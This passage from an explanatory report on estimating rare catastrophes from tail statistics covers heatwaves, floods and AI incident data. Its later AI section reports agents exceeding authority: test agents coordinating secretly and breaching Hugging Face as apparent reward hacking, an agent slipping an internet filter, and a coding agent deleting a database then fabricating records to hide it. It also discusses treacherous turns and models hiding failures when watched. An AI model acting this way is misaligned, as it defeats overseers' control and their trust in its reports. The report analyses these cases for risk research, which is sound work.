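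One explanation is that the mechanism had changed. Damp soil cools the air as water evaporates from it. Once the soil dries out, more of the sun's energy heats the air, and the hotter air dries the soil further. In *2021 North American heatwave amplified by climate change-driven nonlinear interactions* (2022), Bartusek, Kornhuber and Ting argue that decades of warming and drying may be moving this normally wet region into conditions where the feedback matters. The region was 10°C hotter than normal, and the past relationship of temperature to air pressure and soil moisture accounted for about 7°C of that. They attribute the other 3°C to interactions between the causes, probably including the soil feedback.

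They also ran a climate model with and without the feedback. A June as abnormally hot as that of 2021 occurred about once in 1,400 years with the feedback and about once in 500,000 years without it. The ratio is about 400, but its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 4,000,000, so the experiment does not establish that the feedback makes such months more likely.

The other explanation is bad luck on top of a warmer climate. McKinnon and Simpson (2022), in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?*, searched 50 runs of a climate model for places with a similar spread of summer temperatures. Heat as extreme as that of 2021 occurred there, though very rarely. Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2022), in *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, found comparable events in a 1,000-year simulation without human influence on the climate, and the weather patterns behind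 them resembled one another. Past heatwaves in the real atmosphere also had similar ingredients, and *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes several of these as exceptionally large in 2021. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fits a generalised Pareto distribution to temperatures in Portland, Oregon, and gets a heavy tail with no upper limit.

| Study | Event | Average interval between such events, in years |
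|---|---|---|
| McKinnon and Simpson | Hottest day at the most extreme stations, with the warming trend removed | about 100,000 |
| Lucarini and colleagues | Equally abnormal week at six locations, pre-industrial climate | 21 to over 1,000 |
| Bartusek and colleagues | Hottest day averaged over the region, climate of 2021 | about 200 (95% interval from 25 to infinity) |
| *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* | Heat like that of 2021 in Portland | 300 to 1,000 |

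The events differ, so the figures need not agree, but a range this wide shows how little the observations alone can settle.

A second experiment by McKinnon and Simpson gives the best evidence that the fitted limit was wrong. They took 351 places in the climate model where an extreme heatwave had occurred and fitted the usual distribution to the 71 years before each heatwave. The distribution passed a standard test of fit at 350 of them. At 64% of the places, it gave the heatwave a probability of zero, even though the same simulated physics had produced both the heatwave and the earlier years.

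Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, reach a similar conclusion with real data up to 2020. When they fitted each weather station separately, allowing only for greenhouse gases, 38% of stations passed their estimated upper limits in 2021. Adding drought, Pacific Ocean conditions and urban growth reduced this to 28%. Letting nearby stations share information reduced it to 10%, and accounting for one heatwave hitting many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. However, they already knew the 2021 temperatures that the model had to explain, and without the measure of urban growth the last figure is 9.4%. Still, most of the temperatures that had seemed impossible fell within the new limits without any new mechanism.

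Bad luck in a warmer climate seems the more likely explanation. Dry soil plausibly amplified the event, but this is unproven. An event beyond a fitted limit is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism, because often the limit estimated from 70 years of data was too low. Such an event is also a good reason not to treat a negative ξ as a guarantee of safety.

### Floods that jump when the soil is full

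Floods can become much larger once a storm exceeds a certain size, even when nothing about the river has changed. Suppose the soil in a valley is full after 100 mm of rain from one storm. Until then, 10% of the rain runs off into the river, and afterward all of it does. A 100 mm storm sends 10 mm into the river, while a 150 mm storm, with 50% more rain, sends 60 mm, or six times as much.

If no storm in the record exceeded 100 mm, runoff was always 10% of rainfall. An engineer who extended that pattern would expect 15 mm of runoff from the 150 mm storm, a quarter of the true amount. Even perfect measurements of every recorded flood would show no sign of the step. The mechanism existed all along, unlike a new mutation in a virus, but the extrapolation fails in the same way because the record contains no event from beyond the boundary.

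### Weather disasters that became less deadly at the top

A change among the largest events can also lower the risk of catastrophe. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data* (2024) compares the sizes of deadly disasters in EM-DAT decade by decade since 1900. In recent decades, the deadliest floods and storms have become rarer relative to smaller ones. The only entry in the flood and landslide category with more than 100,000 deaths after 1950 is China's Great Famine. The proportions of large and small geophysical disasters, which are mostly earthquakes, have stayed fairly constant.

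| Type of disaster, 2000–2019 | Tail exponent α | Share left after a tenfold rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Floods and landslides | 0.96 | about 1/9 |
| Storms, extreme temperatures and fog | 0.81 | about 1/6 |
| Earthquakes and other geophysical | 0.46 | about 1/3 |

Better protection is probably the cause. Large floods develop slowly enough for people to receive warnings and move, and clean water, food and shelter save lives afterwards. These measures seem to have done little to reduce the number of deadly weather disasters, so judging them by that number would miss most of their benefit. Extrapolating from today's small floods with an exponent from the 1930s would also badly overestimate the risk of a huge one.

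Better recording of small disasters could have produced the same pattern, but the analysis relies on the range of sizes where the records look complete, which should remove most of the problem. Earthquakes also provide evidence against this explanation, because better reporting alone should have steepened their curve too. The comparison is imperfect, since seismographs already alerted people to large earthquakes a century ago, so earthquake records had less room to improve.

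Analysts could detect this change because it affected many events, across a wide range of sizes, over several decades and around the world. A change that affected only events with at least a million deaths would not have altered the same curves.

### Evidence from physical models and experiments

A physical model can produce events that have never happened if it contains the right mechanism. Fischer and colleagues asked whether climate scientists could have used an existing model to foresee the 2021 heatwave. No heatwave in 930 simulated years was as extreme, once they allowed for the season and for the model's slightly exaggerated variability. They then restarted the model between five days and about three weeks before the peak of each of the five largest heatwaves, running it at least 100 times from each starting point with tiny random changes to the atmosphere. For four of the five, the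 hottest rerun was more extreme than the 2021 heatwave.

Nuclear engineers do something similar with a precursor. The results also bear on the dispute over the cause. One of the five heatwaves followed unusually wet weather, which suggests that such heat does not require dry soil. For the Chicago area, where recent summers have been fairly mild, the same method produced heatwaves 6 to 7°C hotter than any on record. Fischer and colleagues urge great caution about that figure because it comes from a single model.

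An analyst can also replace a fitted limit with one derived from physics. *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land* (Zhang and Boos, 2023) proposes such a limit from a theory of when hot air becomes unstable and rises. Unlike a fitted limit, it doesn't depend on which temperatures happened to occur in the last 70 summers. But a theory or model can still leave out an important mechanism. *Nonlinear interactions amplify the most extreme midlatitude heatwaves* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that current climate models underestimate by 80% the nonlinear part of the interactions that amplify these heatwaves. If so, the absence of an extreme heatwave in a simulation is only weak evidence that one won't occur.

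Experiments can create conditions more extreme than any in the record. In the flood example, the engineer could sprinkle water on a few plots of ground until the soil is full, rather than wait for a 150 mm storm. This would show that runoff jumps at about 100 mm. The plots may not represent the whole valley, but even a rough measurement of the soil's capacity is more useful here than another 20 years of data on small floods.

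### When there are early signs

A mechanism that starts at different points in different places tends to leave evidence before its first catastrophe. The valley had no warning because all its soil filled after the same amount of rain. Suppose instead that half the soil holds 60 mm and the other half 140 mm. An 80 mm storm then overfills the shallow half and sends 17 mm into the river instead of 8 mm. A record of moderate storms would show that flow into the river rises faster above 60 mm of rain, and the engineer could investigate before a storm fills the deep soil too.

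An intermediate quantity often changes before the outcome does. During a storm, a soil moisture gauge would show the ground filling with water while the river was still low. In the heatwave case, Bartusek and colleagues found that the most extreme temperatures before 2021 also tended to be higher than air pressure and soil moisture alone would predict. When they compared 1979–1999 with 2000–2020, they found a 98% probability that the link between dry soil and high pressure had strengthened, but only a 71% probability that the link between dry soil and heat had. An analyst in 2020 might have seen a reason to study the soil, but could hardly have justified forecasting a record-breaking summer.

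The most useful signs are events that cross the boundary and then stop. Suppose the new mechanism causes an average of 0.0025 events a year that kill a million people, but only one crossing in 100 becomes such an event. Crossings would then happen once every four years on average. An analyst who could recognise them could rule out a mechanism that active after 12 years without a crossing, instead of 1,200 years without a catastrophe.

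| Share of crossings that run to completion | Crossings per year if 0.0025 complete | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 120 |
| 100% | 0.0025 | 1,200 |

As with Concorde's tyre bursts, the analyst has to estimate the share of crossings that would become catastrophes from another source. If that share is half, twelve years without a crossing would still be consistent with up to 0.125 catastrophes a year.

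The analyst also has to recognise a crossing. When R is 1.2, more than two introductions die out for each one that takes off, so crossings are plentiful, but their size doesn't distinguish them from outbreaks of the harmless twin. Sequencing the virus from every small outbreak could reveal a new strain, and tests of how easily it spreads could then show the danger. A health department that only counted cases would record the same outbreaks without detecting the new strain.

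Some mechanisms would leave no such signs. The boundary may be sharp and not yet reached, or the process may be unstoppable once it starts, so that the first crossing is also the first catastrophe. People can also suppress the small events on purpose. A group planning one enormous attack has good reason to avoid minor ones that would alert the police. AI may be another mechanism without small losses. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a theoretical model in which AI causes no loss until some parameter passes a critical value.

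For a mechanism like these, the analyst has only a causal argument and the Poisson bound, and the bound must count only the years since the mechanism appeared. If it appeared five years ago, T is 5 rather than 40, and a record with no events excludes only rates above 0.6 a year.

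## What AI incidents and near misses can show about AI catastrophe

ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass public in November 2022. Four years later, no AI system had caused an event with a million deaths, but under the Poisson bound that excludes only rates above 0.75 such events a year (3 divided by 4 years). To narrow the estimate, an analyst has to use data on smaller AI incidents, of which the public record now contains thousands.

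### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) draws on news reports submitted by the public and on its editors' own research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026, because software scans the news and AI writes the entries. A project at MIT uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by cause, type of harm and severity, and collects no reports of its own. It has sorted 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

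Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They define an incident as any event that caused harm or could have, including near misses, and a hazard as a condition of the system that could lead to an incident.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents defines an incident as something that caused actual harm, and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm. Its hazards include a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts. These are worries about the future rather than events that nearly caused harm, so they can't serve as precursors. When the AI model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, the monitor labelled it an incident, even though he got them back. Most safety engineers would probably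 call that a near miss.

Most entries also concern harms with no obvious path to catastrophe. In Atherton's batch, 27 are scams and impersonations, 19 are errors in court filings and other formal records, and 12 are fake sexual images. Only 11 involve cyber-security, operational misuse or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Fitting one tail to all 148 would treat these different kinds of harm as one, which is the same mistake as using bus crashes to predict epidemics.

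The databases also contain few events from before an AI system's release. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that these made up no more than a few percent of recorded incidents in any year from 2021 to 2025. Yet several of the most alarming agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

### Why severity ratings don't give a tail

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm. These ratings are ordinal, so they rank incidents without measuring how much worse one is than another. Estimating a tail exponent requires that measurement, so the ratings alone aren't enough.

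Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data as of June 2026. Of 1,498 incidents, 1,166 had a 1 for direct financial harm and 10 had a 5. At most 332 incidents therefore did more than negligible financial harm. If those 332 follow a power law, then

α = ln(332/10) / ln(smallest loss rated 5 / smallest loss rated 2)

and the answer depends on how far apart the two levels are.

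| Smallest 5 divided by smallest 2 | α | Expected losses in the record over 1,000 times the smallest 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.7 |

The same ratings fit all three rows, although the last column varies by a factor of 14. The tracker has numerical criteria behind its levels, so an analyst could work out how far apart the levels are in money, but the ratings themselves would still contain errors. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' later consensus at least that well, which is encouraging, but 0.31 is a low standard. If a rater wrongly gave a 5 to 1% of the 1,166 negligible incidents, the number of 5s would more than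 double.

The scale also stops at 5, so an event with a million deaths would get the same score as any lesser catastrophe. The number of people behind each entry varies enormously too. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each. The 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised general warnings or company statements. Harm therefore rose sixfold if measured by entries, but at least five-thousandfold if measured by cases.

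Giudici and colleagues measure how concentrated the incidents are across the rating levels, without treating the ratings as distances. Environmental and infrastructure harms have the highest values, but they warn that a high value does not mean greater severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that only one incident has a rating above negligible for direct environmental harm, so environmental ratings are concentrated because nearly all of them are 1s. The method may help to sort categories, but it can't estimate how often a much larger event would occur.

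### Press reports and unknown use

Most of these records depend on which incidents newspapers cover. California allows a rare check on them, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20, so slow reporting does not explain the mismatch. They also sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", and the two sources agreed on 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

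This is strong evidence against treating monthly press counts as crash counts, but it probably reflects minor crashes more than severe ones, since newspapers report deaths and ignore scraped bumpers. The AIID's completeness level may therefore be fairly high, but the database could still be useful above that level. However, a threshold set there would leave very few events for any one cause.

Editors' searches also create patterns in the incident records. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, searched earlier local press coverage, and added a cluster of Kosovan incidents. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur.

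Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how much AI was being used. Booth (2026) reports that AIID incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October, but far more people were using AI by then. For self-driving cars, analysts can divide incidents by miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per mile appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, although the fall was not statistically significant. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from how many people had bookmarked eight software projects on a code-sharing site, which is a very rough measure.

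Mengesha and colleagues deal with this by estimating harm and use separately and comparing how fast each is growing. They don't classify the trend when the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, and most estimates of the rate of AI catastrophe have a wider range than that.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Insurers need to know how often AI causes losses and how large those losses get. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by underwriters, insurers and researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. They built an index of incidents from databases, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of use from message counts, spending and similar figures. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 56%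 a year, or about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect some of the current wrongful death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

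More incidents would produce a larger maximum loss even if the tail stayed the same. With α at 1, the typical largest of n losses is proportional to n, so the fourfold rise in incidents over two years should have made the largest loss about four times as large. The jump from one customer's refund to tens of millions of dollars is much larger. But the examples are hand-picked, and they compare a small award with a sum that a plaintiff is only claiming. Losses of this size are also not as new as the sequence suggests, since Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million fraud from early 2024 in which criminals used AI. Trout and colleagues also exclude the multi-billion-dollar copyright cases over AI training, and including them would change how the largest loss appears to have grown over time.

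The MIT ratings support the same conclusion, but they are so unreliable that this is weak evidence at most. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of reports rated moderate or high severity in several types of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, while the total number of reports grew by about half.

A heavier tail would matter more than the falling rate. If incidents quadrupled, as in the index, while α fell from 1.0 to 0.8, losses at least 1,000 times the threshold would become about 16 times as frequent, even though each use of AI had become much safer on average. Something like this is plausible because newer systems can move money and change software, where older ones could only give bad advice. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty update could cause thousands of losses at once.

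### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The most relevant evidence about catastrophe comes from AI agents that did things nobody had authorised. These incidents may be precursors, since several of the agents completed steps that a dangerous AI would also need to take.

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and then moved to contain them. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

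METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. That would make the attack an extreme case of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task-setter did not intend. Containment came a week after the attack ended, so it can't have stopped the attack. If METR is right, the harm may have stayed limited because the agents had few other goals.

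| Event in 2026 | Steps completed | What was missing for a much larger harm | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Communicated secretly, left the test, entered a company's systems | A destructive aim, lasting control | About 700 of 1,200 agents |
| Anthropic's disclosures, July | Breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests; one malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Wider spread, serious damage | 3 organisations |
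| Australian health department website, June | An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access | Damage to essential services | 1 website |
| Meta's internal agent, March | Gave advice that reportedly exposed sensitive data to the wrong employees | Exposure outside the company | 1 incident |
| OpenAI training run, September | Got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | Further access; OpenAI stopped the run | 1 run |
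| UK AI Security Institute runs | Took actions that nobody had sanctioned | Varies with the action | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |

The OECD records the Australian breach, and Atherton's list includes the Meta incident. Most rows include the number of failures but not the number of uneventful runs, so they show that an event is possible but not its rate. To estimate a rate from the company disclosures, an analyst needs to know how many similar tests ended without incident.

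The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, counted its runs and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. The run is the right unit because an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another, so the 19 actions cannot be treated as independent events.

Such a rate is specific to the models and tasks tested. In September the institute reported on simulations in which models could attack software suppliers without being asked to. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. A prediction for Astra based on Sol's rate would have been too low by a factor of 4.6.

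An analyst would need an event tree to estimate the probability of catastrophe from these rates. The branches might be that an agent exceeds its authority, reaches real systems, avoids being shut down, and does harm on a huge scale. Tests can provide a probability for the first branch and perhaps the second. There are no trials of the later ones, so the result would depend on assigned probabilities, as estimates of the risk of nuclear war do.

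### The case for learning from small failures

Some people expect warning shots, which are limited accidents or failed attempts that reveal a danger before it becomes catastrophic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get things right the first time an AI could really overpower them, but argues that they can learn useful things from experiments and failures before then.

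Statistically, weaker systems should attempt dangerous acts and fail before stronger ones succeed. Suppose each generation of models makes 100 attempts at some dangerous act, and an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time in the first generation, 1% in the second and 10% in the third. The first generation has a 90% chance of failing every time. The first success would most likely come in the second generation, after people had seen at least 100 failed attempts.

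The variety of AI systems also helps. Many companies train models, thousands of firms use them, and each combination of model, instructions and tools is a slightly different trial. If one developer's agents start deceiving their users, other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own. No other technology with catastrophic potential has been so easy to test so many times, and nobody can run a nuclear reactor through 10,000 simulated days in a morning.

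Small incidents and catastrophes may also share causes. A model that alters a test in order to pass it is reward hacking on a small scale, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests that reward hacking caused that larger incident too. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. Ignoring instructions and hiding the result are both part of many loss-of-control scenarios, although this agent could reach only one company's database.

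The factors that small and large failures share are a good reason to study incidents closely, but a weaker reason to estimate the frequency of catastrophes from the frequency of incidents. The ratio of small failures to large ones can vary even when they share these factors, as the workplace injury data showed.

### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano was answering, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that some problems may appear only once a system is already dangerous. A weak AI could not realistically overpower its developers, so its good behaviour does not show how it would act if it could. This would be a top-only change, because the earlier incidents all come from systems that could not have produced the new outcome.

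A capable AI system might also avoid failing where people can see it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls one version of this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. The example of the 300 attempts would not apply to such an AI. If it waits until an attempt has a better than even chance of success, its first attempt will probably succeed, and there will be no earlier attempts on record. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), compares the problem to drug testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who passed his tests while doping.

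If AIs hid only some of their unsanctioned acts, people would still record incidents, but the figures would be distorted, as they are when pilots become more or less willing to report. For example, if unsanctioned acts doubled while the share that people noticed fell from 80% to 20%, recorded incidents would halve. The 80% fall in incidents per use could in principle reflect such concealment, but better models and more experienced users are a much more likely explanation, since most of the incidents are mundane errors and misuse that no AI had any reason to hide.

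Copies of one model can fail together, which undermines the claim that many agents give many trials. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies, n copies are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For the 1,200 agents at OpenAI, a correlation of 0.1 gives about 10 trials and a correlation of 0.5 gives 2. These agents also talked to one another, so it seems safest to count the whole affair as one trial. Treating 700 out of 1,200 as a 58% chance that an agent will join an attack would be a serious mistake.

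Developers also replace models before much data can accumulate. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing an agentic system, deploying it and learning from it takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Eight months without a catastrophe rules out only rates above 4.5 a year. Pooling a model's record with those of earlier models gives a longer record, but only if the models are similar in the ways that matter for catastrophe, which is disputed.

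The agent incidents of 2026 support Christiano on whether informative incidents happen before a catastrophe. Very capable systems still failed visibly, in large numbers and often for trivial ends, and people learned about secret coordination between agents without a disaster. A strong version of Yudkowsky's view, in which nothing informative happens beforehand, looks hard to defend. The incidents don't rule out a weaker version, because none of these agents had a realistic chance of taking lasting control, and their failures don't show what a system with that chance would do. The list also can't include any system that successfully hid its behaviour.

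When people act on a warning, they also change the rate they are trying to measure. After the breach of its health department's website, Australia announced an AI safety regulator with powers to require rapid incident reports. If such measures work, a rate calculated from 2026 incidents will be too high for 2027. Meanwhile, the reporting rule will increase the number of recorded incidents.

### Which AI harms suit which method

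A single estimate for "AI catastrophe" would mix harms that need different evidence.

| Harm | Evidence to borrow from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices and faces | Losses in money, from insurance claims and police records | Many victims never report it |
| Self-driving car crashes | Near collisions and crashes per mile | One bad update could affect every car at once |
| Dangerous answers from language models | Probability of a harmful output per query | The answer is only the first step to harm |
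| Agents that break into computers | Precursors per run, separately for each model | Nobody has measured the last steps |
| A fault at a major AI supplier | Past outages and faulty software updates | Few events, each affecting thousands of firms |
| Loss of control of a much more capable AI | Causal argument, with precursors as a check | There may be no comparable smaller event |

Fraud is the best candidate for fitting a tail distribution, because losses are plentiful and can be measured in money, but the distribution should be capped at the most a fraudster could plausibly steal. For dangerous answers, the forecasts of rare outputs described earlier can extrapolate from a test to wide use. A numerical estimate is least justified for loss of control, the risk people most want one for.

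Future observations could make continuity between small incidents and catastrophes look more likely. Analysts could run a hold-out test across generations, using earlier models to predict each new model's rate of unsanctioned actions before testing it, and be right several times in a row. Investigators could also keep finding the same causes in mid-sized incidents as agents spread to hundreds of systems, then thousands. Either result would support extrapolating a step or two further up the scale, but not all the way to a million deaths.

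A break would look more likely if a rate jumped between models in a way that earlier trends had not suggested. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% might be an example, but two models are too few to show whether it is a jump or part of a steady climb. Another sign would be a new kind of serious event with no smaller versions before it. The most worrying sign would be a fall in reported incidents while checks hidden from the models find more. That would mean the models had learned to detect when people were watching, and every rate computed from visible failures would be too low by an unknown amount.

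## Stating an estimate when the extrapolation may not hold

A regulator deciding whether to pay for a safeguard needs a risk estimate even when the analyst suspects that a new mechanism has made the record of past incidents misleading. The analyst can give an honest one by reporting two separate numbers, the risk extrapolated from the record and the probability that the record is misleading.

### What to report

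1. Define the event, the unit and the period. "Events per year that kill at least a million people, over the next ten years" is clear enough. "The risk of disaster" is not.
2. Give the extrapolated rate from the preferred threshold and tail model, with an interval that allows for the choice of threshold.
3. Give the same rate for other reasonable thresholds and tail models, including the ones the analyst dislikes.
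4. List the mechanisms that could cause the event but are absent from the data. For each, give the probability that it exists and the rate it would add.
5. Add everything up, and show the separate terms next to the total.

For the invented record, the second and third steps might produce this table. (The intervals don't yet allow for the choice of threshold.)

| Fit | Million-death events per year | 95% interval |
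|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 0.00025 | 0.00012 to 0.0005 |
| Power law, threshold of 100 | 0.00025 | 0.00004 to 0.0015 |
| Generalised Pareto, threshold of 10 | 0.00025 | 0.00007 to 0.0009 |
| Exponent of 1.2 above 1,000 deaths | 0.00006 | assumed, not fitted |
| Power law, epidemics only | 0.0025 | 0.0006 to 0.01 |

The interval in the first row covers a factor of four, but the central estimates differ by a factor of 40. An analyst who published only the first row would be hiding most of the uncertainty. (The first three rows agree so well only because the invented record follows a power law exactly. The estimates from the real terrorism data differed far more.)

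### A separate term for new mechanisms

If p is the probability that a new mechanism exists and r is the number of catastrophes it would add per year, then

expected rate = extrapolated rate + p × r

This is the earlier mixture of old and new mechanisms, but the analyst doesn't know whether the new one exists. Suppose that the new mechanism, if it exists, adds million-death events at a rate of 0.0025 a year, as in the earlier example.

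| Probability of the mechanism, p | Expected rate per year | Share due to the mechanism | p after 40 years without an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00025 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.000275 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.0005 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.0015 | 83% | 47.5% |

The last column shows how little a quiet record helps. If the mechanism exists, it has a probability of e^(−0.0025 × 40), or 0.905, of causing no event in 40 years. By Bayes' rule, the 10% becomes 0.1 × 0.905/(0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9), or 9.1%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 960 quiet years. The judgement about the mechanism therefore matters far more to the answer than anything the analyst could do to the fit. (An analyst who already had the 40 quiet years in mind when choosing 10% shouldn't count them again.)

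The record is stronger evidence against very active mechanisms, because they would probably have caused a catastrophe already. With a starting probability of 10%, the separate term is at most about 0.001 a year after 40 quiet years, whatever the value of r. But if the mechanism may have appeared as recently as five years ago, the maximum rises to about 0.008 a year.

The total is an average of two possibilities. With p at 10%, the average is 0.0005, but the analyst believes that the rate is probably 0.00025 and may be 0.00275. The average is the right number for calculating the expected yearly loss, but someone planning hospital capacity would also want to see the higher rate.

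Nobody can show that p is 10% rather than 8% or 15%, but the decision often doesn't require that much precision. If a safeguard is worth its price whenever the rate exceeds 0.001 a year, the regulator should buy it when p is above (0.001 − 0.00025)/0.0025, or 30%. Two experts who put p at 2% and 15% would both advise against buying it, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement about p to make this decision.

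### Discounting the borrowed data

Medical statisticians can limit how much data from old trials influence the analysis of a new one. One method, the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 pools them at full weight, according to the 2026 paper *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*. In between, N₀ old patients count as roughly a₀ × N₀ new ones.

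Setting a₀ to 0.1 for the invented record makes its 1,000 events count as 100. The uncertainty factor rises from 2 to about 10, so the interval runs from 0.000025 to 0.0025 a year. The central estimate stays at 0.00025 because discounting the events doesn't change the power law.

Statisticians can also estimate a₀ from the data. If the old and new data differ at all, the estimate goes to zero as the data accumulate, according to *ANPP* (2024), a paper on borrowing from several old trials. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, proved that even perfect agreement never leads to complete pooling. The method is therefore cautious, provided there are new data to compare with the old.

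A robust mixture prior combines two models, one in which the old data are relevant and one in which they are not:

prior = (1 − w) × prior from the old data + w × vague prior

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) interprets w as the probability, before seeing new data, that the old data are irrelevant. The weights then change depending on how well each model predicted the new data.

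*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) gives an example from a drug trial with six placebo patients. Eight earlier trials had 179 placebo patients, and a hierarchical model turned their results into a prior equivalent to data from about 43 patients, with an average response rate of 26%. Suppose four of the six new patients respond. That result has a probability of 0.043 under the old-data prior and 0.143 under a uniform prior. If the two priors are combined with equal starting weights, the weight on the old data falls to 0.043/(0.043 + 0.143), or 23%, and the estimated response rate is about 55%. The old-data prior alone gives 31%. In the real trial only one of the six responded, which would have raised the weight on the old data to about 70%.

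The elastic prior, one of several newer versions in *From priors to performance* (2026), instead widens the borrowed estimate when the two data sets agree poorly. But every self-adjusting method works only if the conflict is detectable. In the robust mixture, for example, the old information loses weight when a conflict is detected (*Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials*, 2026).

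For million-death events, the new mechanism doesn't affect how often smaller events happen, so data on smaller events don't change the models' weights. The 40 years without a catastrophe favour the model without the mechanism by 1 to 0.905. This is the same calculation that lowered p from 10% to 9.1%.

A robust mixture can even make an analyst too confident in the extrapolation. Suppose 500 new events, all with fewer than 10,000 deaths, give an α of 1, as the old record did. An analyst who began with equal weights on the old α and on a vague prior from 0 to 3 would now put about 96% of the weight on the old α. The data justify that confidence for events with 10 to 10,000 deaths, but the analyst would be applying it to events with a million deaths.

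### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general argument for a separate term. A risk calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

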